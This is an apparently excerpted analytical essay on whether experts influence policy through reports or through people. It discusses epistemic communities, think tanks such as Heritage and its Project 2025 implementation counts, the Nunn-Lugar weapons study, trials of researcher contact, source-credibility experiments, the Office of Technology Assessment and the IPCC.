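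This complicates Haas's claim that ideas need people to carry them. Negotiators had absorbed the idea that services are a form of trade, so it outlasted the influence of the people who had promoted it, much as Weiss's enlightenment model would predict. A funder of those experts would have got most of the benefit in the first few years.

John Ikenberry's case study covers British and American plans for the world economy after the Second World War. The two countries disagreed over trade, particularly Britain's preferential tariffs within its empire. They made much more progress on money, because Keynesian economists on both sides, including John Maynard Keynes at the British Treasury, agreed on much. The result was the Bretton Woods system of stable exchange rates. Haas calls this a limiting case, because expert agreement was possible only in areas "removed from the political whirl".

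High office doesn't guarantee influence either, because the office has to control the decision. In 1983 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, proposed a bilateral treaty on air pollution, and the White House ignored him. Haas took this as evidence that ecologists lacked access to the decisions that mattered, even though the agency's head was on their side.

Adler and Haas (1992) accepted much of this. In their conclusion to the special issue, since translated into Spanish as *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, they say that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped create. This makes power and expertise complements, since experts can help a powerful state decide what to pursue, but their ideas may go nowhere without such a state behind them.

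### Which cases, and which experts?

Researchers adopted the theory much faster than they tested it. In *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) found 638 works in 54 disciplines that cited Haas's introduction. Few of these works tested whether the experts they described shared all four kinds of belief. Most used "epistemic community" loosely for any group of experts who advise governments.

Scholars have also tended to study successes. Dunlop describes Haas's cases as extreme examples that show the most influence experts can have. Haas's method encourages this, since he suggests looking for members among experts who already have access, such as those who repeatedly appear on lists of delegates to international meetings or who brief diplomats. This search would miss a network with the same shared beliefs that never got anyone into a delegation, so researchers can't use it to tell how often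 such networks fail.

Governments sometimes create these networks themselves. Dunlop distinguishes networks that form independently from those that decision-makers assemble to justify a policy. The Delors Committee, which Amy Verdun studied, is an example of the second kind, because European leaders had already decided on a monetary union and the committee worked out how to create it. Experts in that position can still have a lot of influence over how the goal is reached, but a study that credits them with the whole policy will overstate their effect.

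Other critics doubt that the experts are as independent as Haas suggests. Ronald Krebs argues that they may be pursuing their own careers or their country's interests, and that leaders consult them more on technical details than on basic questions of foreign policy. James Sebenius, writing in the 1992 issue, thought that a community often wins by bargaining and building coalitions, like any other political group. A 2007 survey by Mitchell and colleagues of nuclear scientists in the United States and Europe gives the critics some support, because the scientists' policy preferences varied with their country and whether they leaned left or right.

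#### Cross's reply

Cross thinks these objections are fairly easy to answer. Many expert communities are already inside government, so their members don't have to persuade a minister to give them access. To address the neglect of politics, researchers can compare communities that faced similar obstacles and ask why some did better. Uncertainty is nearly constant in international affairs, so experts can influence policy gradually without waiting for a crisis.

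Cross's main proposal is to ask how strong an epistemic community is, rather than whether a group counts as one. A strong one selects its members competitively, trains them rigorously, meets often (preferably informally), and shares professional norms and a common culture. In the European Union's military committee, for example, when a government's rigid instructions conflict with the group's consensus, its senior officer will often stay away and have a deputy read out the instructions. If Cross is right, training matters partly because it teaches people to trust each other, which a test of what they learned would not measure.

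These replies create new problems. Cross would include ambassadors, generals and religious leaders in the category if they share professional expertise and policy goals, which makes membership even harder to define. When the experts are already officials, it is also hard to tell what the network added. The generals might have reached the same agreement because their governments wanted one. Cross also leaves others to test the hypothesized link between cohesion and influence, and a group that has just won an argument may look more cohesive than it was.

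#### Comparing countries

Haas said that a robust study would compare countries where an expert community was active with countries where it wasn't, and look at policy before and after. Few researchers have done this. Anthony Zito did part of it in his study of acid rain policy in the European Union. He chose the EU as an easy test because its institutions give experts many points of access. He concluded that experts are most likely to matter early, before governments know what a change will cost them.

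The existing comparisons show that the same evidence can support opposite policies, and that agreement among most experts may not be enough when a government can find others who disagree. Dunlop studied disputes between the European Union and the United States over growth hormones for cattle. Each side's experts interpreted the same studies differently, and each side used its experts to justify its policy. In South Africa, Jeremy Youde found a "counter-epistemic community" that rejected the mainstream account of AIDS and recommended radically different policies. President Thabo Mbeki's government listened to it for several years, although most of the world's specialists agreed on the cause of the disease.

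Chwieroth's study of economists in emerging markets is still the closest thing to a large-scale test, but he couldn't rule out that governments had appointed people who already agreed with them.

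## Do think tanks get results through publications or appointments?

Members of expert networks like the ones Haas studied need somewhere to work when they are out of government, and in Washington many of them go to think tanks. In *Think tanks and strategic policy-making*, Fraussen and Halpin (2017) follow the political scientist Andrew Rich in defining a think tank as an independent, non-profit organisation that doesn't represent an interest group and relies on expertise and ideas to influence policy.

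In the U.S. Department of State's *The Role of Think Tanks in U.S. Foreign Policy* (2002), the diplomat Richard Haass writes that think tanks produce ideas for officials, supply people for government posts, and host meetings between officials and outside specialists. They also educate the public and sometimes mediate in conflicts. For eight years from the mid-1980s, for example, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace brought together South African politicians, clergy and exiles.

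Haass thought that think tanks had their greatest effect through ideas. In 1992 two think tanks proposed an "economic security council", and the incoming Clinton administration created the National Economic Council. But Haass also considered the supply of people critical in the United States, where a new president has to fill hundreds of senior and middle-ranking posts. Ronald Reagan drew on 150 people from the Heritage Foundation, the Hoover Institution and the American Enterprise Institute over two terms. France and Japan rely on permanent civil servants instead, and think tanks probably have much less influence through appointments in countries like these.

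Officials also move from government to think tanks when their party loses power. Haass had spent 25 years alternating between the two. On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* (2024) describes think tanks as a safe haven where politicians can prepare for their next post and unpopular ideas can survive. While Chicago-trained economists ran Chile's ministries under Pinochet, other Chilean think tanks kept democratic ideas alive. Alejandro Foxley, who had led one of them, became finance minister when elected government returned in 1990.

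### Why influence is hard to prove

In a 2024 survey discussed in On Think Tanks' *Think Tanks and Impact* (2025), 77% of think tanks said they had directly influenced a specific policy, though the survey had no question about how they knew. Small think tanks were about as likely as large ones to report this influence.

Public activity is weak evidence of influence. Think tanks testify to Congress four times as often as advocacy groups do, according to research that Fraussen and Halpin cite. But Democrats invite liberal think tanks and Republicans invite conservative ones, and Rich concluded that think tanks serve the politicians' agendas. The sociologist Thomas Medvetz argues in *Think Tanks in America* (2012) that think tanks depend on universities for scholarly standing, politicians for access, donors for money and journalists for attention. When a think tank gets a policy it wanted, some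 of these allies usually wanted it too, so it is hard to say whose support made the difference.

On Think Tanks argues that direct influence is rare and always beyond a think tank's control. For instance, all the British think tanks that worked on international development opposed merging the aid department with the Foreign Office, but the government went ahead. Appointments can fail too. Peru kept its schools closed for two years during the COVID-19 pandemic, longer than any other country, although its education ministers for most of that time were former directors of two leading think tanks. The ministers may have been unable to change the policy, or they may have agreed with it, but having run a think tank did not lead them to act on education specialists' warnings.

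These examples are all failures, so they can't show how often think tanks succeed. Haas's examples of expert networks have a similar limitation because they are all successes. The Iraq War is also a doubtful example. On Think Tanks counts it as a case of governments ignoring think tanks, but scholars at several think tanks, including Brookings, had argued for the invasion.

The 2025 article is partly a reply to this argument. It defends a slower kind of influence, much like Weiss's enlightenment, in which think tanks gain expertise and officials come to understand a problem better. It also warns that when a government adopts a think tank's proposals without examining them, its institutions may be weak, or the think tank may be working for a funder with a large stake in the result.

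### Comparing many think tanks

Studying many think tanks at once avoids relying on hand-picked cases. *Think Tanks*, an article in the *Journal of Comparative Economics*, uses data on US states over time to estimate how free-market think tanks based in each state affected eight economic policies. The think tanks moved several of these policies in the direction they wanted, but lobby groups had a far larger effect.

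The study also found that people held more favourable views of markets where these think tanks were active, and treats this as a sign that the think tanks had some of their influence through ideas. But the think tanks may not have caused those views, because donors may prefer to set up free-market think tanks in states where voters already like markets. A measure of a think tank's presence also can't separate the effect of its reports from that of former staff who went to work for the governor.

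The best data on publications come from *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026), which covers about two million policy documents that more than 200 think tanks and 100 government bodies produced between 1998 and 2021. When government bodies cited outside documents that referred to at least one scientific publication, those documents came most often from think tanks, and this was especially true for Congress. The outside documents they cited that had no scientific references came mostly from other government bodies.

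This makes think tanks an important way for science to reach officials, although a single scientific reference is a low standard for calling a document science-based. Committees in both chambers cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats were in control and right-leaning ones more when Republicans were. A think tank's existing publications stay the same when control of a chamber changes, so the most likely explanation is that politicians and their staff look for evidence from organisations that already agree with them.

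Kim and colleagues found a similar divide between think tanks. Left-leaning ones cited each other about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and became more insular over the period. Right-leaning think tanks cited their own side a little over twice as often as the other. Whatever their politics, think tanks that used more science were more central in the citation network, meaning that other think tanks cited them. None of these results shows that a policy changed.

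A stricter test would compare the wording of think tanks' reports with that of bills. On Think Tanks doubts that many think tanks could point to a law that repeats the text of their research. Even an exact match would not show whether the publication or an appointment was responsible, because the person who wrote the report may also have helped write the bill.

### Heritage's manuals

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank founded in 1973, has written several plans for how a new president should run the whole government. It wrote the first, the 1,100-page *Mandate for Leadership*, before Reagan won the 1980 election. Heritage gave it to his transition team within days of his victory, and Reagan later handed copies to the Cabinet.

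Husock (2023), in *Investing in Ideas, Influencing Policy*, a guide for donors, says this shows why timing matters. Husock draws on the political scientist John Kingdon's argument that policy changes when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics come together. A think tank can have the proposal ready for that moment, even though it can't determine who wins elections.

According to Heritage, the Reagan administration adopted or attempted two-thirds of the manual's 2,000 recommendations. Husock is unsure about the count but does not doubt the manual's influence. The figure is generous because "attempted" includes proposals that Congress rejected. Heritage provided people as well as the manual, since it was one of the three think tanks from which Reagan recruited. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank founded partly in response to Heritage's success,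 also provided both. In 2008 it published a 704-page plan for Barack Obama, and more than 50 of its staff joined his administration.

The requirement that everyone buy health insurance is a clear case of Heritage influencing law through reports rather than appointees. Alain Enthoven, the RAND economist who had worked for McNamara, came up with the idea, and Heritage helped promote it. Heritage opposed the requirement by the time Obama signed it into law in 2010, so its appointees don't account for the law.

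#### Project 2025

Heritage led a larger effort, Project 2025, before the 2024 election. The project paired a 900-page policy manual with a database of more than 10,000 job candidates, whom its staff had vetted for loyalty to Donald Trump. ProPublica reported that personnel had always been the most important part of the project, in keeping with a Reagan-era saying that "personnel is policy."

The manual was unpopular, and Democrats campaigned against it. Trump insisted during the campaign that he had "nothing to do with Project 2025", according to Michigan Public's *Trump has rolled out many of the Project 2025 policies* (2026). A year after the inauguration, his administration had carried out many of the manual's proposals.

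Counts of how many Project 2025 proposals have been carried out vary by source. Two groups that oppose the plan track 532 domestic proposals that the executive branch can act on. Their results appear in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Project 2025 Executive Action Tracker*, and earlier totals appear in its *Tracking Project 2025 Update* (2025). Heritage gave its own figure in a June 2026 fundraising email, according to Bloomberg Law's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* (2026). Volunteers publish a third count on the website Project 2025 Tracker, and Baio described its early results in *Trump is nearly halfway through Project 2025 agenda*. For comparison, the table includes Heritage's count for Trump's first term, which the Revolving Door Project reports.

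| Plan | Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mandate for Leadership*, 1981 | Heritage | Adopted or attempted | About two-thirds of 2,000 |
| Heritage's proposals for Trump's first term | Heritage, after one year | Implemented | 64% of 334 |
| Project 2025 | Opponents, April 2025 | Initiated or completed | 28% of 532 |
| Project 2025 | Volunteers, after six months | Achieved | 115 of 317 |
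| Project 2025 | Opponents, October 2025 | Initiated or completed | 47% (251 of 532) |
| Project 2025 | Opponents, February 2026 | Initiated or completed | 53% (283 of 532) |
| Project 2025 | Heritage, June 2026 | Implemented | 53% |

Heritage and its opponents agree on 53%, but both have a reason to prefer a high number. Heritage was asking for donations, and its opponents want to show how far the plan has gone. Baio gave the volunteers' result as about 46%, but 115 out of 317 is 36%. Judgements about single items can be unreliable too. In August 2026 the volunteers marked the repeal of the Corporate Transparency Act as completed because the Treasury had stopped collecting the data the act requires, even though only Congress can repeal an act.

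The counts of people vary even more. Axios' *Top Trump picks have ties to Project 2025* (2024) found at least 18 authors or contributors among Trump's nominees. *Newsweek* had found at least 31 people by March 2025, according to American Bridge's *ICYMI* (2025), a press release from a group that campaigns against Republicans. That count included instructors and the founders of allied organisations. DeSmog's *MAPPED* (2025) linked more than 50 senior officials and 70% of the cabinet to groups behind the plan. More than a hundred conservative organisations had joined the project, so most senior Republicans would have had a link to at least one. None of these figures shows how many people got jobs through the database, which we would need to know to judge that part of the project.

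#### Text, appointees or president?

Trump's own preferences probably explain much of the adoption of Project 2025's goals. Many were "long-held conservative desires", according to Axios' *Trump enacted dozens of Project 2025 goals. Here's what's left* (2026). Heritage's president described the organisation's role as "institutionalizing Trumpism", which suggests that the manual drew on Trump's agenda at least as much as it shaped it. At least 140 people from Trump's first administration had helped to create the project. Russell Vought, who wrote the chapter on the president's executive office, had already run the White House budget office in the first term, so Heritage can take little credit for his return to that job in the second.

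Heritage also reported a higher adoption rate in Trump's first year in office than either side reports for Project 2025. The comparison is rough, because the two lists of proposals differ and Heritage staff had helped fill posts then too. But it provides no evidence that the database of 10,000 names raised the share of proposals Trump adopted.

Trade policy is a more revealing case because the manual had two opposing chapters on it. Peter Navarro argued for "fair trade" through heavy tariffs, and another author argued for free trade. Trump raised tariffs and brought Navarro back as an adviser. The manual can't have determined that choice, since it supported both sides. Trump had favoured tariffs for decades, and he chose both the policy and the person. Similarly, the administration moved quickly to dismantle the Department of Education, as Trump had promised, but by the autumn of 2025 it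 had not adopted the manual's proposed ban on mailing abortion pills, which he had not endorsed.

The preparation seems to have mattered more for how the administration carried out what Trump wanted. The manual proposed reviving Schedule F, a rule that would make it easier to fire up to 50,000 career officials. Trump had issued it in October 2020, and Joe Biden had repealed it. Paul Dans, the director of Project 2025, was at the federal personnel office when Trump issued it. Heritage had in effect kept both the policy and some of the people who knew how it worked, and Trump brought the policy back on his first day. Two months later, he ended collective bargaining for much of the federal workforce, using a legal mechanism that the manual had recommended.

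Preparation may also explain the speed. The opponents' tracker reached 28% within about three months, but rose only six points between October and February. A new administration would tackle the easiest proposals first anyway, so some of the early speed would have been there without a manual.

By November 2026 Project 2025's architects were calling it a success, according to the MS NOW report quoted in Political Wire's *How Trump Is Turning Project 2025 Into Policy* (2026). Heritage itself has had a harder time. After its president praised a friendly interview with a white nationalist, several of its top officials left for an organisation founded by Mike Pence.

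### The Harvard study of Soviet weapons

Heritage's manuals and its people reached the White House together, which makes their effects hard to separate. For the Nunn-Lugar law of 1991, a report came first and the people behind it took office later. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991) examined what could happen to the Soviet Union's roughly 27,000 nuclear weapons if the country fell apart. Ashton Carter led the study at Harvard, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation. A university centre isn't a think tank in Rich's sense, but the study was part of a joint project with Brookings and a Stanford team under William Perry.

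Senator Sam Nunn was already worried. Nunn had met Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow after the failed coup of August 1991, and joined Representative Les Aspin in proposing $1 billion in aid to the Soviet Union. They had to withdraw the plan on 13 November because of opposition to foreign aid while Americans were struggling. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, pieces together what happened next:

- On 19 November David Hamburg, the president of the Carnegie Corporation, brought Carter, Perry and John Steinbruner of Brookings to meet Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. Carter briefed them on the study, then stayed behind with three of the senators' aides to draft a new bill.
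- On 21 November Carter repeated the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast.
- On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend up to $500 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. President George H. W. Bush signed the law on 12 December.

Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen opinion in the Senate change so abruptly. Some accounts treat the failed bill as a rough control for the briefing's effect, since it had many of the same provisions and came only days earlier, but a lot else had changed. Lugar's support made the bill bipartisan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*, the new proposal cost half as much as the earlier plan and left out its money for transporting food and medicine. Its sponsors presented it as national security rather than foreign aid.

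Soviet officials had also been lobbying. *So Little Time, So Many Weapons, So Much to Do*, a 1992 article, connects the vote with a visit from the people who ran the Soviet weapons complex, who made "a very compelling case" for help. But this lobbying doesn't seem to fully explain the vote, because the deputy minister for atomic energy had asked a group of senators for help around 24 October and the first bill still failed three weeks later. More Soviet visitors came in November, though, so their warnings and Carter's briefing probably reinforced each other.

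Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. Nunn, Lugar and their aides had been working on a similar scheme before Carter briefed them. Speed mattered because Congress was about to go home for the year and the Soviet Union dissolved in December. On this view, the study mainly brought the law forward by some months, when a delay could have meant losing track of nuclear material.

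Personal ties also brought the study to the senators. Carnegie had paid for research and meetings on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, and Carter and Perry had often met Nunn and Lugar at those meetings. One of Carter's former colleagues told the researcher Sara Kutchesfahani that the study gave Congress the content for its law and that the senators had the skill to pass it, but that without the existing relationships the study and the senators might never have come together. The written work, the legislators and the personal ties complemented one another. Much of this evidence comes from the people and foundations involved, who had reason to remember the study as decisive, although Soskis's sources also include a doctoral thesis and a National Defense University case study.

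#### What the Pentagon posts added

Perry and Carter joined the Clinton administration after the law passed. Perry became Deputy Secretary of Defense and then Secretary, according to NTI (2012), a security organisation that Nunn co-founded. Carter became an assistant secretary responsible for the Nunn-Lugar programme.

Their posts may have affected what the money achieved, though they can't explain the vote. The bill left it to the president and the defence secretary to find the funds in existing budgets, and in November 1991 a White House spokesman had said no extra aid was needed that year. Unenthusiastic Pentagon officials could have left much of the money unspent. With Perry and Carter in office, people who had argued for the programme were in a position to protect it.

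By the end of 2009 the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up all their warheads. Some of this would have happened without American help, since the Soviets could already dismantle about 2,000 weapons a year, according to the Los Angeles Times. Soskis left the programme's implementation for further research, so it is unclear how much Perry and Carter achieved that other officials would not have.

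It is also unclear whether the research got them their jobs. Perry had already been one of the Pentagon's most senior officials in the late 1970s and would have been a strong candidate without it. It is more plausible that the research helped Carter as a credential, since he had briefed 16 senators on a subject he would soon be in charge of.

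## How much do credibility and personal contact matter in science advice?

Ashton Carter got to brief 16 senators on Soviet weapons partly because Nunn and Lugar already knew him. People who study science advice tend to think such ties matter a great deal. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver et al., 2014) covers 145 studies of what helps officials use evidence and what stops them. The most commonly reported help was collaboration and good relationships between researchers and officials, and contact of some kind came up in more than two thirds of the studies. The most common barriers were poor access to good, relevant research and research that didn't arrive in time.

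Personal contact complements written reports, partly by getting the right document to the right official on time. A researcher who talks to the ministry every month knows that it will decide about flood rules in March, and sends two pages in February. Contact can therefore ease barriers that at first seem to be problems with reports alone, such as when an official can't find a relevant study or gets it too late.

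The review is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because most of its studies reported people's perceptions or experiences of what had helped. Only 14 had documentary evidence of how officials used research, and 11 had observations of it. The review also counted each study equally, so its totals show how often people mention a factor, not how much difference it makes. Officials may also befriend researchers whose conclusions they already like, in which case relationships and research use would go together even if neither caused the other.

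Academics wrote or co-wrote 137 of the 145 studies, and policymakers helped write three. The answers hardly varied between rich and poor countries, or between health and other fields, although a health ministry in Malawi and a police department in the United States would presumably face different obstacles. Oliver and colleagues suspected that the studies agreed because they had all used similar methods. More than a decade later, *Enablers and barriers for policymaker engagement in health research* (Guerrero-Torres, Ismail and colleagues, 2025) noted that most accounts of the subject still came from researchers.

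### Testing contact

If contact helps, programmes that create it should produce results, but few have been publicly evaluated. In *What works to promote research-policy engagement?*, Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for such programmes, mainly in Britain, and found 1,923 activities at 513 organisations, including policy briefs, training days, networking events, secondments and dozens of prizes. Only about 6% of the activities had a public evaluation, and none of the prizes did. The evaluators had often worked on the project they were judging.

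Participants usually said they valued the events and networks. Research partnerships led to more collaboration, but tended to benefit researchers more than officials. Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues found no robust evaluation showing that officials used more evidence as a result. They caution that this doesn't mean the programmes are useless, since hardly anyone had checked.

Their search ended in December 2020, just before the results of a randomised trial in the US Congress came out. In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to one of two kinds of help with child and family policy. Staff in the first group told a trained go-between what they were working on and then met researchers who knew that subject. The control group got publicly available research materials.

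Over the next six months, about 23% more of the offices in the first group introduced bills that contained research language. The two groups were equally likely to introduce bills on children and families, so contact seems to have changed the content of the bills rather than the number of offices introducing them. Staff in the first group also valued research 7% more as a way of understanding problems, which Weiss calls conceptual use, but no more as a way of settling particular decisions.

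This is the best evidence that contact has an effect, but the effect may be shallow. "Research language" included any reference to a study and any call for a new one, and a sponsor can add either without changing what the bill would do. Most introduced bills also never become law. The offices in the first group received material chosen for their needs, while the others got general resources, so the trial can't separate the effect of meeting a researcher from the effect of getting more relevant material.

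Some of the same researchers then tested something closer to the report channel. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) sent 3,034 state legislators and their staff up to 75 emails during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, each linking to a short summary of research. Another 1,016 legislators got no emails. Those on the mailing list wrote 24% more social media posts that combined COVID-19 with research language. Posting is easier than legislating, so this figure isn't comparable with the one from Congress. The emails were also partly personal, since they went out under a researcher's name and each mailing led to about two exchanges, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify. Still, the emails reached thousands of offices, far more than the few dozen reached by the meetings.

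### The same text from a different source

An official might trust a piece of research because of personal contact or because of the name on the cover. Doberstein (2016), in *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, tested the effect of the name with 701 policy analysts in four Canadian provincial governments. The analysts read summaries of research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax rule for couples, and rated each one on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all". The summaries came from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, but many of the analysts saw some of them under a false source, with the text unchanged.

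In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein describes two of the largest effects, both from the first round of the experiment, in British Columbia. A paper by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, got the lowest average rating of all the minimum-wage research when analysts knew who had written it. When the label instead credited University of Toronto academics, its odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%. A paper by Toronto economists did very well when correctly labeled, but its odds of a higher rating fell by 68% when the label credited the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank.

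Changes in odds sound larger than the matching changes in percentages, but these effects would be large in percentages too, as two examples with invented starting shares show. If 30% of analysts found the Fraser paper credible under its own name, the odds would be 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by four gives 12 to 7, or about 63%. If 80% found the Toronto paper credible, a 68% fall in the odds would lower that share to about 56%.

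On average, analysts trusted academics most, then think tanks, then advocacy groups. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research from Academics, Think Tanks, and Advocacy Organizations* (2017) replicated this result in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, and found that analysts trusted sources with a more ideological reputation much less.

Credibility therefore matters separately from content. The analysts could reasonably consider the source, because a summary doesn't show what it leaves out. An analyst who knows that a think tank always opposes minimum wages has good reason to suspect that its summary omits something. Doberstein thinks the analysts sorted sources sensibly but relied too heavily on the label and gave academics a "free pass".

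Officials may rely on labels partly because they find it hard to judge a study's quality. For instance, those in the Brazilian experiment gave too little weight to sample size.

#### Whose credibility is it?

The labels in the Canadian experiment named organisations, and nothing suggests that the analysts knew the individual authors, so the credibility measured was mostly the institution's. A Toronto economist would probably lose some of it by moving to a think tank, and a new graduate hired by the university would gain some before writing anything. A research institute that officials already trust can therefore give its staff credibility simply by employing them.

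Contact builds trust between particular people. Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues found that even programmes meant to build lasting links between institutions mostly depended on individual researchers and officials, who often did more than their jobs required to maintain those links. When one of these people moves, the link may be lost. Martin (2025) adds that the well-connected "stars" who feature heavily in the literature are unusual, and that many owe their access to a privileged social position. Their success is therefore partly a selection effect, and a training programme could not easily reproduce it.

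Personal credibility can also have very little to do with expertise. Hawkins's *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge* reports a trial in which students invited more than 2,000 Peruvian officials to look at a website of research findings. The officials responded far better to American students than to Peruvian ones, but the student's gender made no difference.

An organisation's reputation also affects different audiences differently. The career analysts in Canada rated organisations with a known ideology as less credible, whereas committees in the US Congress cite think tanks that share their politics. A new institute therefore has reason to look like a university if it wants to influence civil servants, but may do better by looking like an ally if it wants to influence a party.

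### What Congress kept and what it lost

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that members wouldn't depend on the president's agencies to tell them what a new technology would do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office produced about 750 assessments and papers, and many readers found them balanced and authoritative. Others complained that they were slow, costly or biased, and that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. By 1995 the office had a budget of $22 million and around 200 staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. That year a new Republican majority that had promised to cut congressional staff ended its funding.

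More than 100,000 pages of the Office of Technology Assessment's reports are still online at the site of its *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Congress therefore kept nearly all of the office's written work, but it lost the staff who produced it.

Most obviously, Congress could no longer ask the office new questions, including about technologies that appeared after its reports were written, or check with it which parts of those reports still held. Congress also lost a convenor, since the office had regularly put experts and interest groups who disagreed on the same panel. Part of the work later passed to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, but it produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. (Many of the older office's 750 publications were shorter papers, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable.) In 2019 the accountability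 office set up a new science and technology group and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140.

The staff's knowledge and their reports were produced together, and Congress lost the future supply of both when the office closed. The closure is therefore not evidence that the people mattered more than the reports. It does show that old reports are a poor substitute for people who can write new ones.

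Nobody can say how much worse American laws became because the Office of Technology Assessment closed. Even while it was open, its reports only occasionally had a clear, identifiable effect on Congress, according to The Scientist's 1995 commentary *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*. On 29 October 2026, five representatives from both parties introduced a bill to create a successor. One of them, Bill Foster, said in a press release that Congress had not been adequately prepared for complex technical issues (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). But Congress never repealed the law that set up the old office, so it could have revived the office at any time by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

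### A report that governments approve line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) comes closer than any other advisory body to influencing policy through its reports alone. Two United Nations agencies set it up in 1988. It has a small permanent staff and does no research of its own. Every few years, hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess the published literature. When the report is done, they go back to their universities, and the panel doesn't try to place them in ministries.

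Governments help to write the Summary for Policymakers, the most important part of the report. They agree the outline at the start and comment on drafts. At the end, their delegates meet the authors for several days to go through the summary sentence by sentence, and everyone has to accept each one. Delegates can ask the authors to reword or drop a sentence, but the authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report.

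This procedure makes the summary useful in a way that an ordinary review article is not. Saudi Arabia and Germany have both accepted every sentence, so in later climate talks neither can easily dismiss one as the opinion of a few scientists. Any official can quote the summary without knowing who wrote it. It is a nearly pure case of influence through a report, except that its authority comes partly from who took part in approving it.

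The approval process can keep evidence out of a summary. In 2014, delegates removed charts grouping countries' emissions by income from one summary because some governments feared the charts would be used against them in negotiations. The analysis stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

Even a successful IPCC report usually needs people to apply its findings. Its 2018 report *Global Warming of 1.5°C* found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to keep warming to that level. The Committee on Climate Change, a standing body of experts with its own staff and a legal duty to advise the British government, worked out what the finding meant for Britain and recommended a target of net zero by 2050. Britain made that target law in June 2019. Governments had already promised in the Paris Agreement to balance emissions and removals in the second half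 of the century, so the report mainly added a deadline to an aim they already shared. It had less influence on governments that were less committed to that aim. At the UN talks in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused even to "welcome" the report.

### The price of access

IPCC authors keep some distance from ministers. Advisers who get closer can have more influence, but they can also do more harm. In 1942 the physicist Frederick Lindemann, a close friend of Winston Churchill, sent him an estimate of how many Germans British bombers could make homeless. C. P. Snow recounts in *Science and Government* (1961) that two other scientists, Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett, thought the figures were five or six times too high but lacked Lindemann's access to Churchill. Britain had already decided to bomb cities some weeks before Lindemann wrote. The criticism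 may have failed because the estimate supported what the government was already doing, which would make this a case of symbolic use.

Roger Pielke Jr. argues in *The Honest Broker* (2007) that advisers get into trouble when they hide which role they are playing. In the flood example, an "issue advocate" would urge the housing minister to make sellers disclose past floods. An "honest broker" would set out disclosure, stricter building rules, public insurance and doing nothing, with the likely results of each, and leave the choice to the minister. Pielke accepts both roles but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which an adviser claims that the science requires disclosure when the choice depends on how much one cares about buyers, sellers and taxpayers. If enough advisers do this, politicians will start to treat all scientists as partisans.

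Sheila Jasanoff had already questioned whether advisers could separate science from policy so neatly. *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her study of the scientific committees that advise American regulators, showed that regulators constantly ask questions science can't settle alone, such as how many tumours in rats should count against a pesticide. A flood expert has the same difficulty, because someone must decide whether a "flood-prone" house is one that floods every fifty years or every two hundred. That choice looks technical, but it determines which sellers have to disclose. Even an honest broker has to make such a judgment when choosing which four options to list.

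Jasanoff argues that scientists and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins, and that committees gain authority when they do this well. On this view, working closely with officials is part of a scientific adviser's job, and the danger is presenting the negotiated result as pure science. The IPCC fits this account, because its summaries carry weight as a result of open negotiation over their wording.

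Keeping a distance also has drawbacks, as the Office of Technology Assessment found. Erica Goldman writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that members of Congress on the office's board at first had their own aides working inside it. By 1977 a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over, and the board's Republican vice chair had quit. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels. The office's reports set out options without recommending one, much as Pielke would advise. In 1984 the office, which had earned the trust of both parties, refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

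Goldman argues that the office closed because too few members used it. This can't be the whole explanation, since the new majority wanted to cut staff whatever members thought of the reports, but an office that more members relied on would have had more defenders. Goldman draws on work by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice has to be credible (technically sound), legitimate (fair to all sides) and salient (relevant to a decision someone is making now), and that "most efforts to enhance one succeed at the expense of the others". The office was credible and legitimate but not salient. Academic research takes years, while a politician may have weeks or months to act, according to *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*. An adviser who stays away from politics may not know when such an opportunity arises.

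Advisers who get close to policymakers and stay independent may not last long either. In 1970 Richard Garwin, a physicist on President Nixon's Science Advisory Committee, testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973.

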